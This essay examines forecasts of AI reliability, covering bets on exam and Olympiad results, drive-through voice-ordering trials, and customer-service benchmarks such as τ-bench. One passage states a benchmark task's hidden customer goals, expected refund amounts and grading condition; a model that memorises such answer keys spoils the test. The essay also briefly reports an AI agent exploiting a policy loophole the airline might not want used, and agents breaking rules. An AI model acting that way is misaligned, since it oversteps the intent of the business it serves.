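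His explanation, that base rates failed him, is only partly right. He used the base rate for technologies living up to their hype, but an AI could pass six economics exams and still fall short of its hype. Comparing ChatGPT with its predecessors would have been more useful. One reader of his first post had noted that a couple of years earlier, people were comparing GPT-3 to seven-year-olds.

Caplan also worried that GPT-4's training data might have included the answers, since he had published them on his blog in January. Friends assured him that the data ended before then. To make sure, he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams it could have been trained on. Caplan (2023) reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

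The grades depend on who writes and marks the exam. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the March answers himself and awarded 66, seven points fewer than Caplan did. Around the same time, an economist at the University of Rochester tried GPT-4 on nine questions from recent final exams there, and it scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. The exam may have been harder or the marker harsher, but an A from Caplan clearly didn't predict the grade another professor would give.

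Later models also did well in other subjects, though unevenly. In *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), Blair-Stanek and Tobin recall giving their law exams to OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025 and grading it on the same curve as their students. It earned grades from A+ to B.

Caplan's grading scale also leaves a lot of room for mistakes, because an A starts at 60 out of 100. GPT-4 scored only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, and Caplan complained that it failed to apply basic supply and demand. It made up the marks on other questions. A bank's chatbot can't offset a poor answer this way, because the customer who received it doesn't benefit from good answers given to others.

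### Seven milestones, any two of them

Nine months before his bet on AI, Barnett had taken the other side. In April 2022, a post on the LessWrong forum argued that there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. Barnett later reviewed the list and explained what he had got wrong.

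| Milestone | What it required | Barnett in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A very large training run | Over 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | On course if computing kept doubling every six months |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
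| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level ones right first time | Incorrect code could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | Perhaps easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | An error rate below 1%, at close to human speed | Still thought he was right |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Less than most people drive in a lifetime |

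An even-money bet on "no more than one" sounds safer than it is. If the seven milestones were independent and each had probability q, Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning would be

$$(1-q)^7 + 7q(1-q)^6,$$

which falls below one half once q passes about 23%. They could therefore think every item on the list unlikely and still expect to lose. The threshold is higher if the milestones tend to occur together, as several would if one new model did well on all the tests.

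Only two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on a version with a 2030 deadline. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Several readers pointed out that somebody who expects a catastrophe before 2030 has little use for winnings paid in 2030, so the low turnout doesn't show that few people believed in fast progress.

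Later in 2022, a Google model did far better on MATH than any earlier model, and Barnett downloaded the problems to read them. Some were simple enough for the calculator website Wolfram Alpha to solve. The previous record was only 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point for each.

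By December, Barnett had changed his mind about a problem closer to customer service. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything after it, but he writes in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) that using ChatGPT and similar models persuaded him this wasn't a strong barrier. He relied on his own conversations with them and gave no measured error rate. A model that makes such a mistake once in thirty conversations could easily have given him the same impression.

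Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded that December, so nobody had to rule on the milestones one by one. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that wasn't enough to meet the first milestone, which required over 80% in each of the 57 subjects. OpenAI reported a score of 94.8% on MATH for its o1 model in September 2024, and AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Those two results alone were enough to lose the 2026 bet.

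On Manifold, Barnett explained that he hadn't realized that "extrapolating past trends reveals that we are expected to lose" unless progress slowed a lot. The training-run milestone is an example. If computing doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, in three and a half years. At constant prices, a training run that used $8 million of hardware at the start would use about $1 billion by the end.

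This explanation fits computing and MMLU, which had several years of results to extrapolate from. It fits MATH less well, where the only earlier record came from a small, old model and Barnett learned more by reading the questions. For the robot, he had no comparable series of scores.

The robot and the Tesla are also the only milestones that set a standard of reliability. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive about 300,000 miles without a major mistake to show that it meets the standard, and the robot would have to handle about 300 loads of dishes without an error. A phone line has to meet the same kind of standard, but it doesn't need physical skills. Barnett still defended only the robot prediction in his retrospective, but he and Besiroglu could lose the whole bet on written tests.

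### Eight percent against sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work on the dangers of advanced AI, but they disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. In November 2021, they looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

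Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold there in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. They staked only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight others should give each man's judgement.

Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 with 28 points, a result Christiano had said in advance wouldn't surprise him. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores two days apart. Both scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems but not the sixth (Willison, 2025). According to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, Google's model worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Earlier that year, Christiano had confirmed in the comments on Manifold's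 *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that only the 2025 contest still counted. He accepted the result, and the market resolved in December.

A bit of credit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so he gains

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

This is the difference between their log scores, using logarithms to base 2 instead of natural logarithms. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less:

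$$\log_2\frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} = \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits},$$

or about an eighth of a bit. The stakes are lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely, so a contest without one would hardly have distinguished them. Each still had reason to accept. By his own probability, Christiano expected to gain 0.04 bits on average, and Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.05.

The bit measures only how accurate Yudkowsky's forecast was relative to Christiano's. Yudkowsky would have earned the same credit if he had said 2% and Christiano 1%, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten his 16% by 1.6 bits. He had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano invited him to name a higher number, which would have earned him more credit as things turned out. When he didn't, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

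Christiano first wrote that people should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight if Yudkowsky won. After a reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, Christiano moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable for people not to change their views much. He had never worked on theorem-proving and described the bet as a test of one intuition about it. He also gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and said that a gold medal without it would change his views less. The two companies' failure on that problem counts in his favor, but neither man gained any credit from it because Yudkowsky gave no figure for that question.

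### From a test score to a phone line

None of these test results required a system the public could use. Willison describes Google's Olympiad entry as a custom research model. According to Maginative, it explored several solutions at once, and the contest allowed an average of an hour and a half per problem. A caller rebooking a flight expects a reply in seconds and may leave out half the problem or change it partway through, whereas an exam question is complete and written down.

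The passing scores also allow far more failure than a business could. Under Barnett's bet, the AI can miss an A on one exam in six, and the Olympiad gold came with one problem in six unsolved. Pass^k can't be calculated from the bets either, because none required an AI to repeat a task. A customer-service test could use the MMLU milestone's minimum score for every subject, which prevented a system from making up for very poor answers in one subject by doing well in the others.

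The results do weaken one argument for long estimates. An airline's refund policy is unlikely to be too complicated for a system that can solve five Olympiad problems. When such a system gets a refund wrong, it more likely misheard the caller, didn't check the record, or handled the same request differently from one call to the next. Improving its mathematics won't necessarily fix these problems.

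Even after losing, Barnett expected high test scores to come well before large practical effects. In the discussion of his bet with Besiroglu, he wrote that his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation and other obstacles to cause long delays.

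There is also direct evidence that ability on tests didn't carry over to other tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but this didn't suddenly enable them to book a flight. As a result, one senior employee at an AI company lengthened his forecast for AGI. He had hoped that training on tasks with easily checked answers would also improve performance on tasks without them. By January 2026, many people thought that newer agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were narrowing the gap between the two kinds of task.

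Booking a flight is easier to check than most everyday work, since a grader can look for the right booking in the airline's database. Yao and colleagues graded their shop and airline agents this way, and a developer could use the same check in training. This is some reason to expect progress on bookings to follow progress in mathematics, with a delay. A developer can't tell from the database alone whether the agent misunderstood which flight the caller wanted, so training would need real or simulated callers whose wishes the grader already knows.

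## Taking orders at the drive-through

A fast-food order is even easier to check than a flight booking, because the customer soon sees what is in the bag. Ordering is also a clear example of a narrow domain, since the menu is short and drivers want only a few kinds of thing, though they can ask in any words they like. McDonald's, Wendy's and Taco Bell have all tried to automate order-taking, and they set dates for some of their plans. Their record is also a test of Brooks's claim that businesses adopt software slowly.

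### From the speaker to the kitchen

A driver might ask for "two cheeseburgers, one without onions, and a large Coke, no, make that a medium". The system has to recognize the words, interpret them, match them to menu items, confirm the order and send it to the kitchen.

Recognizing speech at a drive-through is difficult because customers' accents vary and the microphone also picks up engines, rain and children in the back seat. Restaurant Business' *Taco Bell is expanding drive-thru AI to hundreds of restaurants* describes the number of dialects and ordering habits in the US as the issue for large chains. Once the system has recognized the words, it must apply "without onions" to the right burger and "medium" to the drink. If the customer is changing a large Coke to a medium, it must replace the large one instead of adding a second drink.

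Customers don't always use the menu's names. The system at Wendy's had to learn that someone who asks for a milkshake wants a Frosty, as Kell reported in *Inside Wendy’s drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster* (2024). Combo meals also cause errors. One customer who wanted chili instead of fries got both and paid for the extra side.

The system confirms the order by reading it back or displaying it. McDonald's latest system shows the finished order and its price on a screen, according to *McDonald's tests AI drive-through system in US* (Ellichipuram, 2026). The kitchen can still get a correctly recorded order wrong, for example by packing coleslaw instead of fries.

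Small failure rates add up over five steps. If each step goes right 98% of the time and nothing later corrects a mistake, the customer gets the right food

$$0.98^5 \approx 90\%$$

of the time. For 99% of orders to be right, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. A good confirmation step makes this easier, because the driver can catch earlier mistakes.

A joke order can cause trouble even when the software transcribes and interprets it correctly. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* mentions a customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water. Water is on the menu, so the software also needs a rule for rejecting such an order, and a simple limit on quantities would do.

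### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's bought the voice-technology start-up Apprente in 2019 and by June 2021 was testing automated ordering at ten restaurants in the Chicago area. CNBC reported that month that the system got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to take about one order in five. Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, expected voice ordering at drive-throughs in five years, but not in the next year or so. He warned that going from ten restaurants to 14,000 would mean handling many more menus, dialects and kinds of weather.

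Later that year, McDonald's agreed to sell the team behind the technology to IBM, which continued the work. The trial grew to more than 100 restaurants before McDonald's ended it in June 2024. *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024) reports that McDonald's planned to remove the systems by the end of July, and that several TikTok videos had shown them getting orders wrong. McDonald's said it still expected to use voice ordering and would decide on a future system by the end of the year.

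McDonald's statement about ending its trial with IBM gave no technical reason. The videos show that bad mistakes happened, but not how often, so it's hard to tell whether errors, costs or the choice of supplier ended the trial.

### Wendy's goes slowly, Taco Bell has doubts and expands

Wendy's began testing in June 2023 at one restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, using a language model from Google Cloud. Kell describes a cautious trial in which company staff spent thousands of hours in the dining room talking to customers and crew. Service at the test site was 22 seconds faster than the regional average. Sixteen months later, Wendy's had the system in 36 of its more than 7,000 restaurants worldwide and planned to add more "throughout this year and beyond". In July 2026, Fortune (2026) still described the chain as experimenting.

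Taco Bell moved faster: in July 2024, it had voice AI at more than 100 restaurants in 13 states, and its parent company, Yum Brands, promised "hundreds" by the end of the year. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, told Restaurant Business that the system's accuracy was getting better but "we still have a ways to go".

By late August 2025, the system was in more than 500 restaurants, but Mathews sounded less sure. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Taco Bell's results had been mixed and that the company was considering which tasks still needed staff. Customers had complained of glitches, and some disliked talking to a machine. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), written for students, concluded that, at least for the moment, drive-through ordering "looks like a task only people can handle".

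Ten months later, Taco Bell had the system in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states and had extended its partnership with the supplier, Omilia, as Revell reported in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026). Anyone who took the public doubts as a sign that the technology had failed, and so expected the company to retreat, was wrong about what it would do next.

The expansion is still slow by Brooks's standards for software. Taco Bell had about 7,400 restaurants in 2024, so 890 is roughly 12% of them. The expansion added about 390 restaurants in those ten months, and at that pace of 39 a month, the remaining 6,500 would take another 14 years. Growth could speed up, but PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) still gave the total as "more than 890" in October.

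### McDonald's tries again

McDonald's now has a system called ArchIQ, built with Google. Its voice agent, Archy, takes orders in English and Spanish. In June, almost exactly five years after Kempczinski's forecast, the Washington Times (2026) reported that five US restaurants were testing it, half as many as in the 2021 test.

In September, the company told investors that the US rollout would start in 2027. Durbin (2026) reports an accuracy of 90% for Archy in *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*.

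| Company and date | What it planned or expected | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, June 2021 | Voice ordering in about five years | Five US restaurants in a test by June 2026 |
| McDonald's, June 2024 | A decision on a future system by the end of 2024 | Working with Google by August 2025, with a US rollout date announced in September 2026 |
| Taco Bell, July 2024 | "Hundreds" of restaurants by the end of 2024 | More than 500 by August 2025 |
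| Wendy's, October 2024 | More restaurants that year "and beyond" | Still experimenting in July 2026 |
| McDonald's, September 2026 | US rollout to start in 2027 | Not due yet |
| Checkers & Rally's, December 2026 | More than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027 | Not due yet |

The vaguest targets were the easiest to meet. Taco Bell could have met its target with 200 restaurants or with 900. Kempczinski's forecast came true if he meant the industry, since Taco Bell alone had hundreds of working systems by 2026, but it was too early if he meant a normal part of ordering at McDonald's. In the table, only the Checkers & Rally's target has both a number and a deadline. None of the targets includes a standard for accuracy, so a company could meet any of them with a system that often gets orders wrong.

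### What the percentages count

Intouch Insight sends mystery shoppers to drive-throughs across the US, where they pose as ordinary customers and report what happened. It has made three sets of 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI and describes them in *Emerging Experiences* (2025), its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and its *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026).

| Date of visits | AI took the whole order | Right order at the AI restaurants | Right order in the comparison study |
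|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| June–July 2025 | 72% | 83% | 87% |
| June–July 2026 | 64% | 91% | 89% |

The fall to 64% is misleading because the 120 visits in 2026 include 28 on which voice AI took no part in the order, though the restaurants reportedly used it. The AI finished 77 of the other 92 orders, or 84%, compared with about 77% on the same basis in both 2025 rounds. However, the three chains weren't the same each time. Burger King was in the 2026 group, for example, while the January 2025 group included Bojangles, a chicken chain.

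The rise to 91% needs just as much care, because the figure must include the 28 visits without AI. The exact figure is 90.8%, which matches 109 correct orders out of 120 but no whole number out of the 92 visits with AI. If staff got all 28 of their orders right, the orders involving AI were right only 88% of the time. The measure also includes the kitchen's mistakes, because it covers what ended up in the bag.

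In mid-2025, the AI took 72% of orders by itself and got 81% of those right, so it handled only 58% of all orders both alone and correctly. Of the about 25 orders it began and then passed to an employee, 95% were right. The sample is small, but it suggests that the handoffs prevented mistakes.

A comparison of chains shows why a high unassisted completion rate can be a bad sign. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* breaks down the January 2025 visits and praises Bojangles, where employees stepped in on only 3% of orders, against 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. It omits the accuracy scores, which were 78% for Bojangles, 80% for Wendy's and 93% for Taco Bell. With forty visits to each chain, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that the system with the fewest handoffs took orders best.

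Sources also disagree about the completion rate. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites *QSR Magazine*'s 2026 report for the claim that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, double the previous year's rate. Intouch Insight's count for the same three chains was 77 of 92. A stricter definition of "without intervention" might explain the gap, but until the gap is explained, forecasters should not assume they know what either figure measures.

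McDonald's puts Archy's accuracy at 90%. Trend Hunter's *AI-Powered Drive-Thru Systems* reports a different measure, a franchise owner's estimate that the system finished roughly 90% of orders in the test without passing them to a person. If both figures apply to the same orders, the share that Archy got right alone could be anywhere from 80%, if none of the wrong orders were passed to a person, to 90%, if all of them were.

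At Checkers & Rally's, voice AI takes about 1.1 million orders a month. PYMNTS reports that the share needing help from the crew has halved since January. That could mean a fall from 30% to 15% or from 4% to 2%, so the halving alone doesn't show how reliable the system is.

### Workers the customer doesn't know about

In an earlier study, Intouch Insight found that 95% of orders were right when mystery shoppers believed they were talking to voice AI, compared with 89% overall. The shoppers could report only the help they noticed, and they had no way to know whether a person in another building was correcting the orders.

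Presto Automation sold voice-ordering technology to chains including Checkers and Carl's Jr. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that, according to Presto's own filings, off-site workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated human order-taking. According to the commission, the vast majority of orders taken by Presto's own version of the technology had needed a person.

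When remote workers help with orders, the unassisted completion rate is almost meaningless unless the company specifies whose help it counts. Suppose remote workers correct 70 of every 100 orders and the restaurant's own crew steps in on another five. The system then handles 95% of orders without the crew, but only 25% without any human help. Only the 25% figure is relevant to a forecast of when machines will be able to do the job.

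Remote workers can correct a misheard order before it reaches the kitchen, and one person may be able to cover several restaurants. Their corrections also give engineers examples they can use to improve the system. But an outsider who extrapolates from smooth, apparently automated ordering in 2023 will overestimate what the software could do without that help. The 2026 figures for Checkers & Rally's include only handoffs to the restaurant crew, which is a useful measure for a restaurant but doesn't rule out help from workers elsewhere.

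### Do rare requests set the date?

A common argument for long estimates is that software learns the usual requests quickly but takes years to learn the unusual ones. On this view, the date at which a system becomes reliable depends on the strangest few percent of conversations. The drive-through should be a good place to see this, because its limited menu leaves few other sources of error.

The measured errors don't fit the argument very well. Failures to handle a customization, such as leaving out an ingredient, caused 65% of the wrong orders at AI restaurants in January 2025 and 62% in the middle of that year. Intouch Insight told its January shoppers to customize every order, so these requests were more common than usual, but they weren't odd. Removing all the customization errors from the January results would have raised accuracy from 83% to about 94%, even if the system still couldn't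 handle strange orders like 18,000 cups of water.

A defender of the argument could reply that each particular customization is rare. Take a menu with 50 items, each with ten ingredients that a customer can keep or remove. That gives

$$50 \times 2^{10} = 51{,}200$$

possible versions, before anyone orders two things at once. Most of them will hardly ever come up. A system that had to learn each version separately would take a very long time.

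But a new employee who learns what "no onions" means can apply it to anything with onions, without learning each combination separately. Language models generalize in a similar way, though less dependably, so a better model could fix errors on thousands of rare combinations together. Rare combinations are therefore a weaker reason to expect a long delay than requests that have nothing in common.

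Odd requests also matter less when a system can recognize them and call for help. At a drive-through, an employee is a few steps away, and a proper handoff counts as a success. Failures the system doesn't notice do more damage, partly because it continues the conversation as if nothing were wrong. In one such case, a shopper reported that the AI "added five salads to my order", and a person had to confirm that she wanted one of each item.

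A restaurant still needs an order-taker even if only a few orders go to an employee. The Next Web reports that Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, processes more than 100 million orders a year at about 1,000 restaurants, or roughly 270 a day at each. If 16% of orders go to an employee, as in Intouch Insight's 2026 visits, an employee has to step in about 44 times a day. Even at 1%, it would be two or three times. The restaurant can't predict when those orders will come, so somebody has to keep a headset on.

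### Microphones, older software and small savings

People who expect faster progress can blame the delay on poor microphones, the older speech systems that chains started with, or a weak business case, rather than on rare requests. If they are right, the slow progress at McDonald's is weak evidence of what current models could do.

Some evidence suggests that the AI has trouble hearing customers. In mid-2025, 34% of shoppers at AI restaurants had to repeat part of their order, compared with 22% in the main study. In 2026, nearly three in ten still did. Intouch Insight's scores for "speaker clarity" are usually above 97%, but they measure how well the customer hears the restaurant. Employees also take orders through outdoor microphones, and customers repeated themselves less often to them. Bad sound can therefore explain the gap only if people cope with it better than the AI does. To separate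 hearing errors from errors in understanding, a test would need to give the AI the same requests as both clean text and speech, as controlled tests of customer-service agents have done.

The argument that older software was to blame is only partly convincing. McDonald's started its test before ChatGPT existed, and its accuracy has risen from about 85% in 2021 to 90% in 2026. Staff took about a fifth of orders in 2021 and now take about a tenth, by the franchise owner's estimate. However, Wendy's used a large language model from the beginning, and a year and a half later employees still stepped in on a third of the shoppers' orders, and a fifth of the orders were wrong. A modern model helped, but the system still needed long work on menus, sound and handoffs.

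Weak returns explain the slow expansion better than either. In 2024, Mathews said Taco Bell's early tests weren't lowering labor costs, but employees had an easier job and stayed longer. That has some value in an industry where, as PYMNTS notes, 3.5% of workers quit in a single month. But it saves much less than eliminating an order-taker's wages would, and a franchise owner might reasonably wait for the price to fall.

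McDonald's expects more, estimating that Archy will free at least 50 hours of labor per restaurant each week, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would be worth $39,000 a year. But the company's finance chief told investors that it doesn't intend to cut staff, and that employees could spend the time on hospitality or breading chicken by hand. The cash saving would then be smaller, and the return would depend on whether better service brings in more customers.

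Some chains may not want the technology even if it works. In *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*, Betz (2026) reports that Andrew Cathy, the chain's chief executive, said people will keep taking its drive-through orders because personal contact is central to its hospitality. Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-throughs in Intouch Insight's 2026 study, at just over seven minutes a visit, but 98% of its customers were satisfied.

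The number of restaurants with voice AI is therefore a poor guide to its reliability. Taco Bell expanded its system while its technology chief openly discussed the system's faults, and Chick-fil-A would presumably refuse even a flawless one. Chains also compare the system with their own staff, who don't meet the standard of "almost never gets it wrong" either. In the 2026 study, about one in ten orders across 13 chains was wrong, and people had taken most of them.

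## Customer service by chat and voice: test results and deployments

A wrong order at a drive-through can come from the microphone, the software or the kitchen, and a mystery shopper usually can't tell which. Researchers can test the software alone by using simulated customers and a database set up for the test. The best-known such tests began in 2024 with *τ-bench*, which Yao and colleagues built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Sierra has since released two larger versions, and other teams have built similar tests for phone calls.

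### How τ-bench grades a conversation

In one of the shop tasks, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The model's instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

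The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to find out what Mei wants by talking to her. It has the shop's policy manual and tools for reading and changing the database. The manual allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell her to choose, work out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then return only the bottle.

The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change in the final database and the agent's messages included both amounts. The rest of the agent's wording doesn't affect the grade, so researchers can run the same task many times, with the customer's wording varying slightly, and grade every run the same way.

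This works only if each task has a single right outcome, so Yao's team ran every shop task more than 40 times with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, and checked the instructions for tasks where the model rarely succeeded.

GPT-4o, the best model they tested in 2024, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 score in the shop, the chance of getting the same task right eight times out of eight, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have been far lower:

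$$0.612^8 \approx 0.02.$$

So GPT-4o's failures clustered in certain tasks. For example, if it always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and 48% of the time on the rest, it would average 61% and score 25% on pass^8. The real tasks varied more smoothly in difficulty, but a shop could still have found some requests that were safe to automate.

Yao's team also read 40 failed conversations. Four failed because of mistakes in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36, 55% involved a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp or total price. In 25%, the agent took the wrong kind of action, often because it ignored a rule. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged the first on its own, which used up the only exchange the shop allowed. In the remaining 19%, the agent finished only part of what the customer had asked for.

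When the researchers removed the manual, GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 points, but its airline score fell from 33% to 11%. Most of the shop's rules are close to common sense, while an airline's baggage allowance depends on the cabin and the passenger's membership tier. A narrow domain can therefore still be hard if its rules can't be guessed.

### From phone repairs to bank disputes

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, adding technical support for a phone company as a new domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can't switch off flight mode on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) note in *DUPLEXWORLD* that success rates fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves.

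OpenAI reported that no model had scored above 49% on the phone-company tasks when the test came out, and that GPT-5 scored 96.7% two months later. In December 2025, it reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2. These are average success rates, so they don't measure how often a model would get the same task right eight times.

Three months later, the same model did badly on a new domain. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) added a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens. To handle a disputed transaction, the agent may have to find the right policy across several documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The agent can discover some tools only by reading the documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the right documents, performance rose only to 40%, so most failures had causes other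 than finding the right documents.

Scores on the bank tasks have since doubled. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) reports a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, and models from xAI and Meta were within a point of it. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so part of the increase could come from a different set-up.

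The failure rate on the bank tasks fell by about a third in under nine months, while on the earlier phone-company tasks it fell from 51% to 3% in two months. A forecast for the bank tasks based on the phone-company results would have been much too optimistic.

The bank tasks are also the closest test to the phone banking item in Grace's surveys. The best models fail about half of them, even in text, which weakens the case that AI can already do what the item describes. But the results include no score for human staff, who would also struggle with 698 documents. The scores are also for general-purpose models, while the survey asked what a leading lab could build in a year if it concentrated on the job.

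### Twenty-four faulty airline tasks

Some of the agents' apparent failures were due to errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for the other 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes these errors. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. A few tasks asked for changes on dates that had already passed.

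GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks and 51.6% on all 50, which works out to about 34% on the 24 faulty ones.

The faults flatten a trend line as well as lowering it. Suppose an agent improves from 60% to 90% on the sound tasks but stays at 34% on the faulty ones. Its score on all 50 rises from

$$\frac{26(0.60) + 24(0.34)}{50} \approx 48\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{26(0.90) + 24(0.34)}{50} \approx 63\%.$$

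A true gain of 30 points raises the measured score by about 16, and even a perfect agent would score only 68%. Anyone extrapolating from these scores would have expected progress to be about half as fast as it was.

Even a sound answer key can omit a good solution. In November 2025, Anthropic described a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules let the customer upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, though an airline might not want its agents to offer this. The test marked the solution wrong because the expected answer was a refusal.

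Sierra corrected the older domains for τ³-bench with help from Amazon, Anthropic and others, so an unchanged model could score higher in April 2026 than in February. Comparing companies' own figures is also risky. Steel.dev warns on its leaderboard that companies use different prompts, tools and numbers of trials.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, all 50 tasks | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 59% (best of 13 agents, Princeton HAL) |
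| τ-bench airline, 26 sound tasks | – | 83% (best of 13 agents, Princeton HAL) |
| τ²-bench phone company | 49% (best, June 2025) | 98.7% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| τ³-bench bank | About 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

Scores on the airline tasks in τ²-bench may have reached a ceiling. The top four models on one public *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* score between 78.8% and 79.9%. They include Claude Fable 5, which costs 92 cents a task, and Ling 3.1 Flash, a Chinese model that costs about three cents. There are 50 tasks, so nearly every model may be failing the same ten or so. It isn't clear from the scores whether those tasks are hard or still have faulty answers.

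### Did reliability rise less than accuracy?

Average scores leave out whether an agent behaves the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using the 26 sound airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result
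- robustness, or whether the agent still succeeds when tools break, data arrives in a new format or a user rephrases the request
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still have a good average.

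Reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Outcome consistency is the measure of whether repeated runs give the same result. Each task scores

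$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's overall figure is the average across tasks. If it succeeds in four runs out of five, the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five gives 0.04. Five out of five gives 1, but so does zero out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

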